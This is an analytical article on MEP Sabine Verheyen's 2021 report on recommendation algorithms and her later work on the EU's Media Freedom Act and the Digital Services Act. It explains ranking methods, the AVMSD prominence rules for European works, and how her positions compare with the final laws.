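# Sabine Verheyen on recommendation algorithms, cultural diversity and media pluralism

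## Verheyen, the 2021 report and how recommendation systems choose

Sabine Verheyen is a German Christian Democrat who has been a member of the European Parliament since 2009 and its First Vice-President since July 2024. Most of her legislative work concerns media and culture. In 2021, as chair of Parliament's Committee on Culture and Education, she wrote a report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector. In it she argued that the recommendation systems of large platforms can keep users from seeing less popular European works. A recommendation system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will watch, hear or click.

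Her argument combines two older aims of European media policy. One is cultural diversity, here mainly the range of countries and languages in the films, series and music that people come across. The other is media pluralism, which means having many independent media and viewpoints that the public can actually access. On-demand services complicate both aims because a service may hold thousands of titles, while a screen has room for only a few dozen.

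Verheyen came to the subject through the Audiovisual Media Services Directive (AVMSD), the EU's law on television, video on demand and video-sharing platforms. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) lists her and the German Social Democrat Petra Kammerevert as co-rapporteurs for the directive's last revision, the members who draft a committee's report and negotiate its text. Negotiators reached a deal with the member states in April 2018. In her statement in the European Parliament's press release, *Audiovisual media*, Verheyen stressed equal rules for online and offline media and the protection of children, and did not mention ranking. Parliament approved the revision that October by 452 votes to 132, with 65 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Audiovisual media services* (2018).

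She was later rapporteur for the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA), most of which has applied since August 2025. As a vice-president, she also shares responsibility for artificial intelligence with Martin Hojsík, according to the European Parliament's *Sabine Verheyen* page.

### What an own-initiative report can do

The 2021 text was an own-initiative report, by which Parliament states a position and asks for action without making law. Parliament needs such reports because, with a few exceptions, it cannot propose laws itself and must wait for the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. *Examples of Parliament's impact* (Gill, Albaladejo and colleagues, 2024) lists these reports among the ways Parliament can express a view and influence the agenda. It cites a 2020 study for Parliament's constitutional committee, which described them as an underrated means of informal influence.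 Both publications come from Parliament's own research services, so the praise is partly self-assessment.

Parliament also has a stronger instrument, the legislative-initiative report, which formally asks the Commission to propose a law. The Commission has promised to answer such requests within three months and to give detailed reasons if it declines, but Gill and colleagues note that it keeps broad discretion over the answer. Verheyen's report was an ordinary one, to which the Commission responds with a written follow-up document. The European Parliamentary Research Service has compared such documents with what the Commission later did. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's procedures, lists the Commission's reply to the 2021 resolution among the case documents.

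A committee needs permission to start an own-initiative report from the Conference of Presidents, which consists of Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups. Under the current rules of procedure (European Parliament, 2025), plenary amendments to most of these reports can come only from the rapporteur, to take account of new information, or from at least a tenth of all members. Most of the bargaining over the wording therefore happens in committee.

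### From the expert studies to the plenary vote

The committee commissioned background research before it settled its position. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* lists three papers, one each on education, the cultural and creative sectors, and the audiovisual sector. Two, both from May 2020, are relevant to recommendation systems. Caramiaux, in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Cultural and Creative Sectors*, found that using AI for media content raises problems of cultural and linguistic diversity, and called for public measures against discrimination on AI-based distribution platforms.

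The audiovisual paper rested on narrower evidence. For *The use of Artificial Intelligence in the Audiovisual Sector*, Rehm (2020) sent ten questions to 85 contacts at 73 organisations, gave them three working days to reply, and received 22 answers. Eleven came from Germany, and eight of the 22 respondents worked for technology or service providers. Respondents named recommendation engines among the tools they already used, and several wanted an ethical framework that would foster diversity. Rehm presented the survey as exploratory, and his breakdown of respondents has no category for streaming platforms. The survey is a fair guide to what people in the trade used and worried about in early 2020, but not to how often viewers see European films.

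According to the minutes, published in Greek as the European Parliament's *Πρακτικά* (2021), members tabled 403 amendments to Verheyen's draft and the committee adopted 151 of them. The committee approved the amended draft on 16 March 2021 by 25 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. Members of every political group voted in favour; the abstentions came from two national conservatives and two members of the far-right Identity and Democracy group. On 19 May 2021 the full Parliament adopted the resolution by 623 votes to 12, with 61 abstentions.

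That is about nine in ten of the votes cast, but it is weak evidence of what members thought about recommendation systems in particular. The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (2021) has 96 numbered paragraphs covering subjects from school curricula to copyright and faked videos, and only a handful concern how content is ranked. Parltrack records a single vote on the whole report.

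Not all of the report's wording is Verheyen's. Its sentence describing ranking algorithms as a "black box" for users is almost identical to one in an opinion that Ondřej Kovařík, a Czech liberal, drafted for the Civil Liberties Committee. Its demand that consumers should know when they are dealing with an automated decision closely follows an amendment from the Internal Market Committee. Verheyen's own view is clearest in the explanatory statement, where a rapporteur gives her reasons and on which Parliament does not vote.

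### How the ranking works

In the explanatory statement, Verheyen describes personalisation in one line as machine learning that recommends content based on user activity. This process has several steps, and platforms carry them out differently.

A service first records which titles users play, how long each play lasts, what they search for and where they give up. It can also use ratings, but most users rate few titles, so it relies mainly on their behaviour.

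The software then turns the record into predictions. One widespread method, collaborative filtering, looks for resemblances between users. If people who finished a certain Danish crime series also tended to finish a certain British one, the system raises the British series in the ranking of someone who has just finished the Danish one. A common version of the method, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every title a short list of numbers and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded behaviour as closely as possible. To predict how well a title suits a user, the software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

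score = (p₁ × q₁) + (p₂ × q₂) + … + (pₖ × qₖ)

Here the p's are the user's numbers, the q's are the title's, and k is the length of each list. In a made-up example with two numbers per list, a user at (0.9, 0.2) and a film at (0.8, 0.1) get a score of 0.74. The same user and a film at (0.2, 0.9) get 0.36, so the first film ranks higher. Nobody has to define what the numbers stand for, but one may come to reflect a taste for thrillers and another a tolerance for subtitles.

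This method works poorly for titles that few people have watched, because there is little viewing data to learn from. A new film in a small language therefore starts at a disadvantage, whatever its quality. Other methods reduce the problem by comparing titles' descriptions (genre, cast, language, plot) rather than their audiences, and many services combine the two approaches.

A service with a large catalogue often makes a quick first selection of perhaps a few hundred candidates, then scores those with a slower, more exact model. Further rules may remove films the user has already seen, break up a run of near-identical titles or insert something the company wants to promote. The company also decides what the score should predict. A system trained to predict clicks can order the same catalogue quite differently from one trained to predict whether users will finish a film or renew their subscriptions.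 Verheyen's complaint in 2021 was largely that outsiders cannot inspect these decisions.

Finally, the user responds, and the response is added to the data the software uses for its next predictions. Users can click only on what they see, and they look mostly at the top of the screen, so each ranking partly shapes the data for the next one. Engineers know this problem well and can partly correct it by counting clicks in proportion to the number of times a title appeared, adjusting for its position on the screen, or reserving some places for titles on which the system has little data.

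### An invented example

Suppose a video-on-demand service has 1,000 titles. Of these, 300 are European works, meaning films, series and programmes that meet the EU's legal test of European origin. One user's home screen has 20 places, and European works fill 2 of them. Suppose also that this user has no preference either way and clicks on any title on the screen 5% of the time. All the figures are invented. Over 100 visits with the same home screen, they work out as follows:

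| | European works | Other works |
|---|---|---|
| Titles in the catalogue | 300 (30%) | 700 (70%) |
| Places on the home screen | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) |
| Share of the group's titles on the screen | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Appearances over 100 visits | 200 | 1,800 |
| Expected clicks | 10 | 90 |
| Clicks per appearance | 5% | 5% |

The catalogue figure of 30% measures availability, or what users can find if they look. The home-screen figure of 10% measures exposure, and exposure diversity is the variety of content that people see or consume. To match the catalogue, the home screen would need six European titles instead of two. With only two, any given non-European title is almost four times as likely as a European one to appear there.

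Prominence means making certain works easy to find in a catalogue or on a screen. If the service added a "European cinema" section to its menu, one click from the home screen, European works would be more prominent. Availability would stay at 30%, and a user who never opened the new section would still see two European titles among twenty.

The last two rows of the table show how feedback can mislead. A system that only counted clicks would record 90 for non-European works and 10 for European ones, and might treat this as a strong preference that the user does not have. It could then drop one of the two remaining European titles. Dividing clicks by appearances would show no difference between the two groups, but would still give no information about the 298 European titles and 682 others that never appeared on screen.

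A 10% share does not by itself prove harm. Another user might really prefer American comedies, and two European titles in twenty could be generous for that person. Someone else's screen might show twelve European titles. To tell whether a service disadvantages European works, a researcher would need data on many users' screens and a way to separate their tastes from the effects of earlier rankings.

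### Filter bubbles and popular hits

Political debate about recommendations often turns to the filter bubble, in which a user's personalised feed supposedly shows little beyond their existing tastes or opinions. The American activist Eli Pariser popularised the term in 2011. Verheyen used it just before the 2021 vote, in a statement that appears in the EPP Group's *Regulated Artificial Intelligence is the future of education and culture* (2021).

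Filter bubbles are easily confused with a different worry, that recommendations push everyone towards the same hits. In a filter bubble, each user's feed is narrow, but the feeds may differ so much that the audience as a whole watches a great variety of things. If a platform instead steers all its users to the same twenty blockbusters, their feeds are not especially personal, but small European productions still lose out. A measure that helps with one of these problems may not help with the other.

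Neither is the same as a loss of media pluralism. A country may have dozens of independent newspapers and broadcasters while some citizens see the work of only one. Conversely, a varied feed has limited value for pluralism if all its items come from outlets with the same owner.

### What Article 13 of the AVMSD requires

The law that Verheyen helped to negotiate in 2018 deals with part of the problem. Article 13 of the AVMSD, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2010/13/EU* (2018), requires member states to ensure that video-on-demand services under their jurisdiction have at least 30% European works in their catalogues and give those works prominence. Services with a low turnover or a small audience are exempt. These duties do not apply to music streaming or to video-sharing platforms such as YouTube,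 which other parts of the directive cover.

Unlike the catalogue rule, the prominence rule sets no numerical requirement. A recital, one of the explanatory clauses before the articles, suggests several ways to provide prominence: a dedicated section accessible from the home page, a search function for European works, the use of those works in the service's advertising campaigns, or a minimum share of European works among the titles promoted with banners and similar tools. These are optional, and a service could adopt the first two without changing its personalised ranking.

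With 300 European titles in 1,000, the invented service meets the 30% requirement exactly. With a European section in its menu, it can also reasonably claim to meet the prominence requirement, depending on how its member state has written the rule into national law. Article 13 does not oblige it to give European works six of the twenty places on the home screen, or even to keep the two they have. The article sets no minimum share for personalised recommendations and does not specify what services' scores should predict. Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026) reports that the Commission has put off its revision of the directive to the first quarter of 2027.

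## Verheyen's case against opaque recommendations in 2021

Article 13 of the AVMSD leaves services largely free to rank titles as they like in personalised recommendations. Verheyen's argument for going further is in the explanatory statement attached to the European Parliament's 2021 report. It fills three short paragraphs and runs roughly as follows:

1. Cultural works, and audiovisual works above all, reach the public mainly through large centralised platforms.
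2. What people consume there depends on the platforms' own proprietary algorithms.
3. On the largest platforms, outsiders can neither see nor audit the criteria for selecting or recommending a work.
4. Those criteria probably rest on economic factors that benefit only the platforms.
5. Personalised recommendations can therefore keep under-represented works out of the suggestions people receive, which harms cultural and linguistic diversity.
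6. The EU therefore needs a clear legal framework for transparent, accountable and inclusive algorithms.

The first "therefore" is an interpretation. Verheyen mentions the harm before the secrecy and the economic motive, and does not state how they are connected.

### What she supports and what she asserts

Verheyen gives no figures, studies or examples for her claims about recommendations. Elsewhere in the statement she does give figures, writing that fewer than 40% of teachers had taken courses on using digital technology in class during their initial training and that 42% of the EU's population lacked basic digital skills. She also writes that AI's potential impact on education, culture and the audiovisual sector is "rarely discussed and is mostly unknown", which is hard to reconcile with her unqualified statement about how the largest platforms choose what to recommend.

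The committee had two expert papers from May 2020. Verheyen's draft resolution of July 2020 does not list them among its references. A group of Social Democrats around the Spanish MEP Ibán García del Blanco proposed adding them, and the final resolution cites both. Rehm's small trade survey would not have filled the gap anyway.

Verheyen's claim about secrecy is her strongest, because although some services had described their methods in general terms, outsiders could not check those descriptions against the companies' data. Her claim that large platforms dominate distribution is plausible for music and online video, but less so for television, because in 2020 Europeans still watched a great deal of scheduled broadcasting, for which editors choose the programmes. It is also reasonable to assume that commercial services choose their criteria for commercial reasons. But her claim that the criteria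 benefit only the platforms is exaggerated, because subscribers also benefit when they find films they enjoy.

The weakest part of Verheyen's argument is the inference that secrecy and profit-seeking lead to a loss of diversity. A company that wants to keep its subscribers has good reason to show an obscure Estonian film to the few people who would love it. To conclude that profit-seeking hides such films, Verheyen would need a further assumption, such as that hits are safer to recommend or that a service earns more from its own productions. The software can also recommend little-watched titles less often because it has too little data about them, even if the company has no such motive.

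Secrecy about how a service makes recommendations keeps outsiders from finding out whether it is pushing under-represented works out of view. That is a good argument for audits and better data, but it is not evidence that any service is doing so. Secrecy itself does not make recommendations narrow. A bestseller list, for example, is completely transparent and does nothing to promote under-represented works.

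### Her draft and what others added

Verheyen's draft of July 2020, published in German as the European Parliament's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bildung, der Kultur und dem audiovisuellen Bereich* (2020), already contains the explanatory statement's argument in nearly the same form. Only one recital and three paragraphs of the draft resolution cover recommendations or access to diverse media content. The draft resolution mentions neither media pluralism nor filter bubbles.

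The European Parliament's *Amendements 1* (2020), a French-language document, prints her draft beside the changes that members of the culture committee proposed that October. It does not record which amendments passed, but comparing it with the adopted text usually shows where a phrase came from. Verheyen proposed some changes to her own draft with Tomasz Frankowski, a Polish member of her political group. Many others came from Petra Kammerevert, her former co-rapporteur on the AVMSD, and Dace Melbārde, a Latvian conservative.

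| Passage in the final report | In Verheyen's draft | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Recital AG | Recommendations raise questions of cultural and linguistic diversity | All cultural and creative content (Verheyen and Frankowski); data protection (Victor Negrescu, Social Democrat); biased data (Irena Joveva and other liberals); diversity of opinion and media pluralism (Kammerevert) |
| Recital AH | Nothing | Personalisation can serve individual preferences (Melbārde); automatic subtitling and dubbing (Kammerevert) |
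| Paragraph 19 | Nothing | Media organisations should know the main ranking parameters (Women's Rights Committee) |
| Paragraph 23 | Nothing | General AI rules, supplemented by rules for particular sectors (Kammerevert) |
| Paragraph 68 | Nothing | Studies of streaming services' effect on diversity and creators' earnings (Verheyen and Frankowski) |
| Paragraph 77 | Services should not limit suggestions to the most popular works | Music streaming (Verheyen and Frankowski); "black box" (Civil Liberties Committee); explanations and an opt-out (Internal Market Committee; Marcel Kolaja, Greens group) |
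| Paragraph 80 | Recommendations may harm cultural diversity and the prominence of European works | Music streaming and diversity indicators (Verheyen and Frankowski); linguistic diversity (Joveva and others; Melbārde); video-sharing platforms (Kammerevert) |
| Paragraph 82 | An ethical framework for access to diverse content | Action against discrimination (García del Blanco and others); respect for users' choices and preferences (Melbārde) |
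| Paragraph 84 | Nothing | Media companies' access to platform data (Kammerevert) |
| Paragraph 93 | Nothing | Filter bubbles, transparency and users' freedom to choose information (Kammerevert) |

Verheyen mainly contributed the cultural part of the case: the complaint about popular works, the concern for European ones and the extension to music. The part about media pluralism came largely from Kammerevert. In her paragraph on filter bubbles, Parliament states as fact, without citing a source, that filter bubbles are restricting diversity of opinion.

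Verheyen took up that concern herself in May 2021, in a statement to the EPP Group the day before the plenary vote. She said that every user of AI must know what is behind the offer they receive. She warned against limiting people's choices and creating filter bubbles, and called transparency and consumer choice "key". The explanatory statement had described harm to works that nobody recommends, but she now focused on users whose options shrink. She again offered no evidence that this was happening.

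### Remedies

Parliament's remedies range from informing users to setting requirements for the ranking itself. Some would help the under-represented works in Verheyen's argument more than others.

Parliament asks for disclosure more often than any other remedy. It wants media organisations to know the main parameters that determine ranking and search results on other companies' platforms. It also wants users to receive, where possible, an "accurate and comprehensive insight" into recommendations. A producer who learns that a service gives weight to completion rates may understand why a slow film ranks low. A viewer told that a film appeared because she had watched a similar one learns something about that recommendation, but nothing about the titles the service didn't show her.

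Full explanations may also be technically impossible, since nobody defines what the numbers in matrix factorisation stand for. The Internal Market Committee therefore asked for explanations only as far as technically possible. Gilbert Collard and Catherine Griset, two members of the French far right, objected on commercial grounds. In their amendments, they described algorithms as company assets that can take years of costly work, and asked for exceptions to disclosure because of industrial espionage. The final wording, "where possible", leaves open whether commercial secrecy justifies withholding an explanation.

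Parliament also wants users to be able to opt out of recommended and personalised services. The Civil Liberties Committee had gone further, asking that users be able to choose a "neutral order", a ranking outside their usual habits, or no curation at all. The adopted paragraph includes none of these options. A neutral order is difficult to define, because a service with 1,000 titles has to put something first. If it replaces personal suggestions with a list of its most-watched titles, users who opt out get the concentration on hits that Verheyen criticised.

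Verheyen's only remedy that directly concerns ranking is her demand that services not restrict personalised suggestions to the most popular works. Kolaja, of the Czech Pirate Party, wanted to replace this sentence with a duty to make recommendations understandable and let users refuse them. The committee kept her sentence and added the substance of his. Her sentence is loose as a design rule, because a service could claim to comply by showing nineteen hits and one obscure documentary. Parliament also called for "inclusive" algorithms but did not define the term or set a test for it.

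Diversity indicators would make such a test easier to write. Verheyen and Frankowski proposed them for music streaming, to assess cultural diversity and the promotion of European works, but did not specify what to count. An indicator that covered only the catalogue would not capture the problem Verheyen describes. Music would also need its own definition of a European work, since the EU's legal definition is for films, series and programmes. Counting by the artist's nationality, the song's language or the record label's location could give different figures.

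Verheyen and Frankowski also asked the Commission for studies and policy options on AI-based control of streaming services. Their amendment, which Parltrack reproduces in English, calls the impact "detrimental" before anyone has studied it. The final text suggests intent more explicitly, describing this control as "designed to limit diversity". The two members gave no reason why a company would limit diversity on purpose, though it may well do so as a side effect of seeking profit.

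Kammerevert's demand for data access would mainly benefit media companies. Platforms would have to give broadcasters and producers full data on how people use their content, so that these companies could understand their audiences and improve their services. Small producers could then depend less on a platform's account of how their work performs, but the data might also encourage producers to copy whatever already does well. The paragraph contains no privacy safeguards, although elsewhere in the report Parliament insists that all AI applications comply with EU data protection law.

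Verheyen's draft resolution was more cautious about legislation than her explanatory statement. In the statement she stressed the need for a clear legal framework, but in the draft she only suggested an ethical one. Kammerevert turned the suggestion into a request to the Commission and added the call for sector-specific rules, with audiovisual media as the example. Verheyen wrote only that adapting laws such as the AVMSD to AI might need a closer assessment of the urgency and the political momentum.

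In the explanatory statement, Verheyen suggested an AI observatory, which the resolution does not mention. It would harmonise and facilitate evidence-based scrutiny of new developments, to help the EU address the auditability and accountability of AI in the cultural and creative sectors. An observatory would answer her complaint about secrecy more directly than a notice to users, because it could compare what many users see. But she did not say who would run it, what data companies would have to hand over or whether it could impose penalties. Parliament did call for regular independent audits of AI applications in general, as the Civil Liberties Committee had proposed.

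### The benefits of personalisation and translation

The report describes benefits of personalisation as well as threats. In recital AH, Parliament acknowledges that recommendations can often meet individual needs better, including cultural and linguistic preferences. For a Slovak speaker in Ireland, a good system might find Slovak films that a list of national hits would leave out. In the same recital, Parliament says that automatic subtitling and dubbing can help European works reach more people, and in paragraph 81 it asks for more public money for both.

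Translation removes a language barrier that transparency cannot. If a Danish series has no Italian subtitles, few Italians will finish it, and a recommendation system will have little evidence that any of them might like it. Subtitles give the series a chance to find viewers, whose behaviour can then improve its ranking, but they do not guarantee that the system will recommend it. Poor automatic translation could also drive viewers away.

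The report Verheyen presented as rapporteur acknowledged these benefits, but the passages on them came from Melbārde and Kammerevert. In her explanatory statement, she mentioned automated subtitling as an aid for viewers with disabilities and said that AI can empower creators and drive cultural diversity. In May 2021, she described personalised cultural services as part of people's regular cultural experience, especially during the pandemic.

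Melbārde argued in one amendment that personalised content had existed long before AI and should not be singled out. In another, she proposed adding to paragraph 80 that AI-based recommendations can also promote diversity. The adopted text includes neither point in that form.

### Popular works and European works

Two central passages seem to conflict. In paragraph 77, Parliament says algorithms should not privilege specific works by limiting suggestions to the most popular ones. In paragraph 80, it fears that recommendations will undermine the duty to make European works prominent. That duty itself privileges specific works. Both ideas were in Verheyen's draft, so the conflict did not arise from bargaining in committee. She could not consistently defend both if her principle were neutrality between all works.

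In the European Parliament's German version of the draft, Verheyen clearly objects to services that suggest only popular works for the sake of advertising, commercial aims or profit, which points to a narrower principle. She can consistently hold that view and support a public rule that favours European works for cultural reasons. Her position is not neutral, because she accepts that someone may steer viewers towards certain works and disputes a company's right to do so purely for gain. She would still have to explain why lawmakers' cultural aims should sometimes outweigh a prediction of what a viewer will enjoy, but the explanatory statement treats the value of cultural diversity as given.

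Prominence could also be read as a correction for the advantage that popular works gain from feedback. This reading brings the two paragraphs closer, but they still protect different things. Article 13 covers European works, so it includes a French blockbuster that is already popular but not a little-watched Korean film that is disadvantaged by a ranking that favours hits. The two aims coincide only for European works that few people have seen. Defending prominence as a correction would also require evidence that viewers see fewer of those works than they would choose under a fairer ranking.

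A simpler way to reconcile the paragraphs is to apply them to different parts of the service, with a European section in the menu and personalised rows that ignore origin. That would formally satisfy both demands but do little to address paragraph 80's concern about the recommendations themselves.

Respect for users' preferences, which Melbārde added to paragraph 82, complicates each of these readings. In the invented example, raising the number of European titles on the home screen from two to six doesn't make the user worse off, because he is equally likely to click on any title. If he instead clicks on European titles 2% of the time and on others 5% of the time, his expected clicks over 100 visits fall from 94 to 82, or about 13%. He can ignore the four extra European titles, but they replace four others he would have been more likely to watch. However, his 2% rate may partly reflect how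 rarely earlier rankings showed him a European film he might have liked.

The right to opt out raises the same problem, since Parliament does not say whether a user who switches off recommendations could also switch off the places reserved for European works. Two amendments reproduced by Parltrack addressed the conflict more openly. One warned that lists matching users' tastes could undermine cultural diversity. The other said that users must nevertheless decide whether to activate an algorithm, because many people like such lists. In paragraph 82 Parliament asks for diverse content and respect for preferences in the same sentence, but does not say which should take priority when a well-informed user keeps choosing popular works.

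## Her later statements on platforms and news, and the laws that followed

The 2021 resolution was not binding, but the European Commission had already proposed a law that could impose part of what Parliament wanted. The Digital Services Act (DSA), proposed in December 2020, regulates online intermediaries and platforms. Most of Verheyen's later statements concern this bill or the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA). Over time, her focus shifted from films that viewers never come across to news organisations' posts that platforms hide or delete.

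### Her 2021 article on the DSA

Verheyen's November 2021 article for the German cultural newspaper Politik & Kultur, *Vielfaltssicherung in Zeiten der Internetgiganten*, set out what she and her committee wanted from the DSA. Platforms would not have to disclose their algorithms, she wrote, but they should give users a better idea of the criteria behind recommendations, so that users could choose whether to trust them. She argued that recommendations can seriously affect both the formation of opinions and cultural diversity, especially on streaming portals.

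This is her most direct statement on recommendations after the 2021 vote. As with her earlier statements, she gave no evidence for it. It is milder than her explanatory statement, in which she complained that outsiders could not audit the criteria.

Another demand in the article had more influence on her later work. The culture committee wanted to stop platforms from checking content that regulated media had already published under their own editorial responsibility. Verheyen said this would protect editorial independence. The demand concerned platforms' control over journalism rather than how they rank films. She also wanted the DSA to leave the AVMSD and national measures for cultural diversity and pluralism unchanged.

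She thought the committee's proposals had a good chance of entering Parliament's position. The final DSA has no media exemption.

### The draft Media Freedom Act

The Commission proposed the EMFA in September 2022. According to Table.Media's *Media Freedom Act* (2023), Verheyen complained in March 2023 that the proposal contained strong rules for the internal market but nothing on transnational structures. Its rules on media concentration covered only national markets, and she thought they should also cover online platforms as media aggregators. Her criticism was about market power and did not mention recommendations.

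Three days later, in *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*, Verheyen (2023) proposed that authorities consider very large platforms and search engines when they assess how a merger would affect media pluralism. The DSA defines these as services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One of her amendments describes large search engines as controlling "access and visibility" for media content, which is close to her 2021 argument that platforms decide which works reach the public. In her new explanatory statement, she wrote that pluralism also depends on access to a wide range of information, but she did not mention recommendation systems.

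She made larger changes to the rules on how platforms treat news. Under the Commission's proposal, a platform that suspended a media outlet's content for breaking its terms would have had to try to explain its reasons beforehand. Verheyen extended this rule to restrictions and gave the outlet 48 hours to reply. She also barred the platform from acting if the outlet had reasonably demonstrated that the content was lawful in the member state concerned. This ban would have mattered more than the notice period, because a platform could no longer have removed lawful journalism merely for breaking its terms.

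Digital Watch's *Draft report on the proposed European Media Freedom Act published* takes "restrict" to include a platform's algorithm making content less visible, and adds that two days is a long time on social media. The amendment does not mention algorithms, but its wording is broad enough for that reading. It would have covered only decisions against content that broke a platform's terms, however. If an algorithm ranked a news report low because it predicted few clicks, the publisher would have received no notice.

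The draft also took up part of Petra Kammerevert's 2021 demand for data. Companies that measure audiences with their own systems would have had to give each media provider the figures for its own content free of charge, and an independent body would have audited their methods.

Verheyen attached a voluntary list of those who had given her input. Publishers, broadcasters and their associations dominate it. It also includes Netflix, Reporters Without Borders and the University of Amsterdam, but no social media company. The list suggests that she heard most from the publishers' and broadcasters' side of the dispute, though it does not show whose advice she followed.

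### Objections and her reply

Twelve groups representing journalists, trade unions and civil society wrote to Verheyen about the draft. In their letter, published by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, they welcomed her efforts to make the new European Board for Media Services more independent. They objected that she had removed almost all references to editorial independence and recognised a right of media owners to take a leading editorial role. The European Federation of Journalists signed the letter, although it was on her list of contributors.

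The groups did not criticise the 48-hour rule, but they opposed including very large platforms in the pluralism test. They considered this premature and thought it constrained the experts who were to develop the test. They also argued that the Digital Markets Act already recognised the platforms' effect on the media economy. Verheyen's reason for including them is understandable, because a test that ignores the main routes to news would give an incomplete picture of a merger. But the test applies only when companies merge, so it would not cover a platform that changes its ranking overnight without buying another company.

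The final law's definition of a media concentration includes mergers involving online platforms that provide access to media content, as Verheyen wanted. But the law also keeps editorial independence as a criterion for assessing such concentrations, a criterion her draft had deleted.

In September 2023 the culture committee adopted its position by 24 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Media Freedom Act*, members replaced the 48 hours with a 24-hour negotiation window and gave national regulators a role in it. In her statement after the vote, Verheyen spoke of threats to media freedom in several EU countries and did not mention ranking.

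Critics called the protection a "media privilege". Agence Europe's *European Media Freedom Act, “media privilege” fails to convince* reports the objection that it was too similar to the exemption dropped from the DSA. Under any such privilege, a propaganda outlet could call itself a news organisation and use the delay to spread falsehoods. Verheyen defended the text to the press on 26 September, supported by Christel Schaldemose, the Danish Social Democrat who had been Parliament's rapporteur for the DSA.

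Her reply appears in Brussels Signal's *EU mulls censorship protection for approved media outlets*. She said that only editorially independent outlets with transparent ownership would qualify, and that platforms could still act against disinformation "through downgrading, labelling, or blurring". She also wanted to keep "persons like Elon Musk, Zuckerberg or others" from controlling European media.

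This is a fair answer to the charge of immunity, because a right to be heard is much weaker than an exemption. It applies better to the committee's 24-hour window than to her own March draft, which included a ban on restricting lawful content. It is also in tension with her 2021 objection to platforms deciding on hidden grounds what people see, since she now cited their power to downgrade content as a reassurance. She could defend both positions if platforms had to justify each downgrading, but an outlet would still depend on the platform's judgement of what counts as disinformation.

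### What the EMFA requires of platforms

Before Parliament's final vote in March 2024, Verheyen called the law "groundbreaking" and said that European law would protect journalists and the media for the first time. The EPP Group's *Protect media from interference and Instagram* (2024) also describes the new limits on platforms, but her remarks in it are about media freedom in general.

Article 18 sets the rules on platforms. A media company can declare to a very large platform that it discloses its ownership, is editorially independent of governments, parties and non-EU countries, and follows recognised editorial rules. It must also declare that it does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. The platform then tells the company whether it accepts the declaration.

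If the platform later intends to suspend the company's content or restrict its visibility for breaking the platform's terms, it must first send the company its reasons. The company has 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis, but the platform can go ahead despite the reply. The platform must give priority to the company's complaints. If it repeatedly restricts the company's content without sufficient grounds, it must discuss the matter in good faith when the company asks.

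The waiting period does not apply to illegal content or to measures a platform takes to protect minors or to reduce systemic risks under the DSA. Those risks can include disinformation, so Verheyen's assurance about downgrading is broadly accurate.

Article 18 covers some ranking decisions, because a recital in the DSA counts demotion in recommendations as a restriction of visibility, but it applies only where the platform is enforcing its own rules. If a platform wants to demote a regional newspaper's video about police violence because it breaks a rule on graphic images, it must give the newspaper reasons and a day to answer. The newspaper gets neither if the recommendation system shows the video to almost nobody because similar ones have drawn few viewers.

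In 2026 an article in Internet Policy Review argued that the law deepens the media's dependence on platforms. The procedure lends this some support, since an outlet has to apply to the platform for recognition and argue its case before the same company. Verheyen would presumably answer that the dependence already existed and that outlets are better off with a right of reply than without one. A right of reply probably does help an outlet in a single dispute, but the platform still controls access to the audience, which was her own concern in March 2023.

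Table.Media's *Media freedom* (2026) reports that the European Commission issued guidelines on the declarations in February 2026. In an answer to a member of Parliament, the Commission said that in practice platforms must treat media content "more carefully" when moderating.

Article 20, which applies only from 8 May 2027, gives users a right to change the settings of devices and interfaces that control access to audiovisual and radio services. The Commission's proposal gave the home screens of connected televisions, shortcut buttons and search areas as examples, and Verheyen left that passage almost unchanged. A viewer could use the right to move a public broadcaster's app ahead of a streaming service that had paid for first place. The article seems aimed mainly at the choice between services rather than the order of films within one.

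### Enforcement and AI in journalism

Since the EMFA passed, Verheyen has spoken mostly about whether governments will apply it. In a mid-2025 interview with Bulgarian National Radio, *The European Media Freedom Act has nothing to do with censorship* (2025), she said many member states were not ready, and named Hungary and Slovakia as unwilling to implement the law adequately. She rejected the far right's charge that the EMFA was censorship, adding that a debate about the DSA "might be more a situation like that". On the risk of governments misusing the law, she pointed out that the new Board needs a two-thirds majority for its decisions.

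In August 2025, when most of the EMFA began to apply, she said its value would be measured "in action, not words". The European Parliament's *Media Freedom Act enters into application to support democracy and journalism* (2025) identifies her as chair of the parliamentary working group that scrutinises the act's implementation.

In a further interview, summarised on her website by June 2026, Sabine Verheyen wanted the Commission to assess the EMFA by its effects on journalists and newsrooms and to give it more attention in the annual Rule of Law Report. The report's 2026 edition covers national reforms to comply with the EMFA, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *IRIS 2026-7* (2026). The Observatory has also recorded an infringement procedure against Hungary over the EMFA and the AVMSD. These statements by Verheyen concern state pressure, ownership and funding, which affect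 whether independent news exists, and do not address where it appears in a feed.

In October 2026 she gave the Cyprus News Agency an interview that was partly about AI in journalism. An AI-generated summary in Sigmalive's *Αντιπρόεδρος EK* (2026) attributes to her a call for fair licensing deals in AI, which concern payment for the use of journalism rather than how it is recommended. She also regretted that there was still no real European public sphere for news, saying that people in Nicosia, Berlin and Madrid learn about European affairs in very different ways. She proposed that the EU communicate more accessibly.

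The Cypriot culture site Parathyro reports that in the same interview she called for the EMFA to be fully applied and supported giving AgoraEU, a planned programme for culture, media and civil society, 10% more than the €8.6 billion the Commission had proposed. She also criticised lawmakers for adding requirements to legislation without properly counting the cost of implementing them.

### Her 2021 demands and the DSA

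The DSA turned several of Parliament's 2021 demands into law for some services. Article 27 requires online platforms, except most small companies, to state in their terms the main parameters of their recommendation systems and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling.

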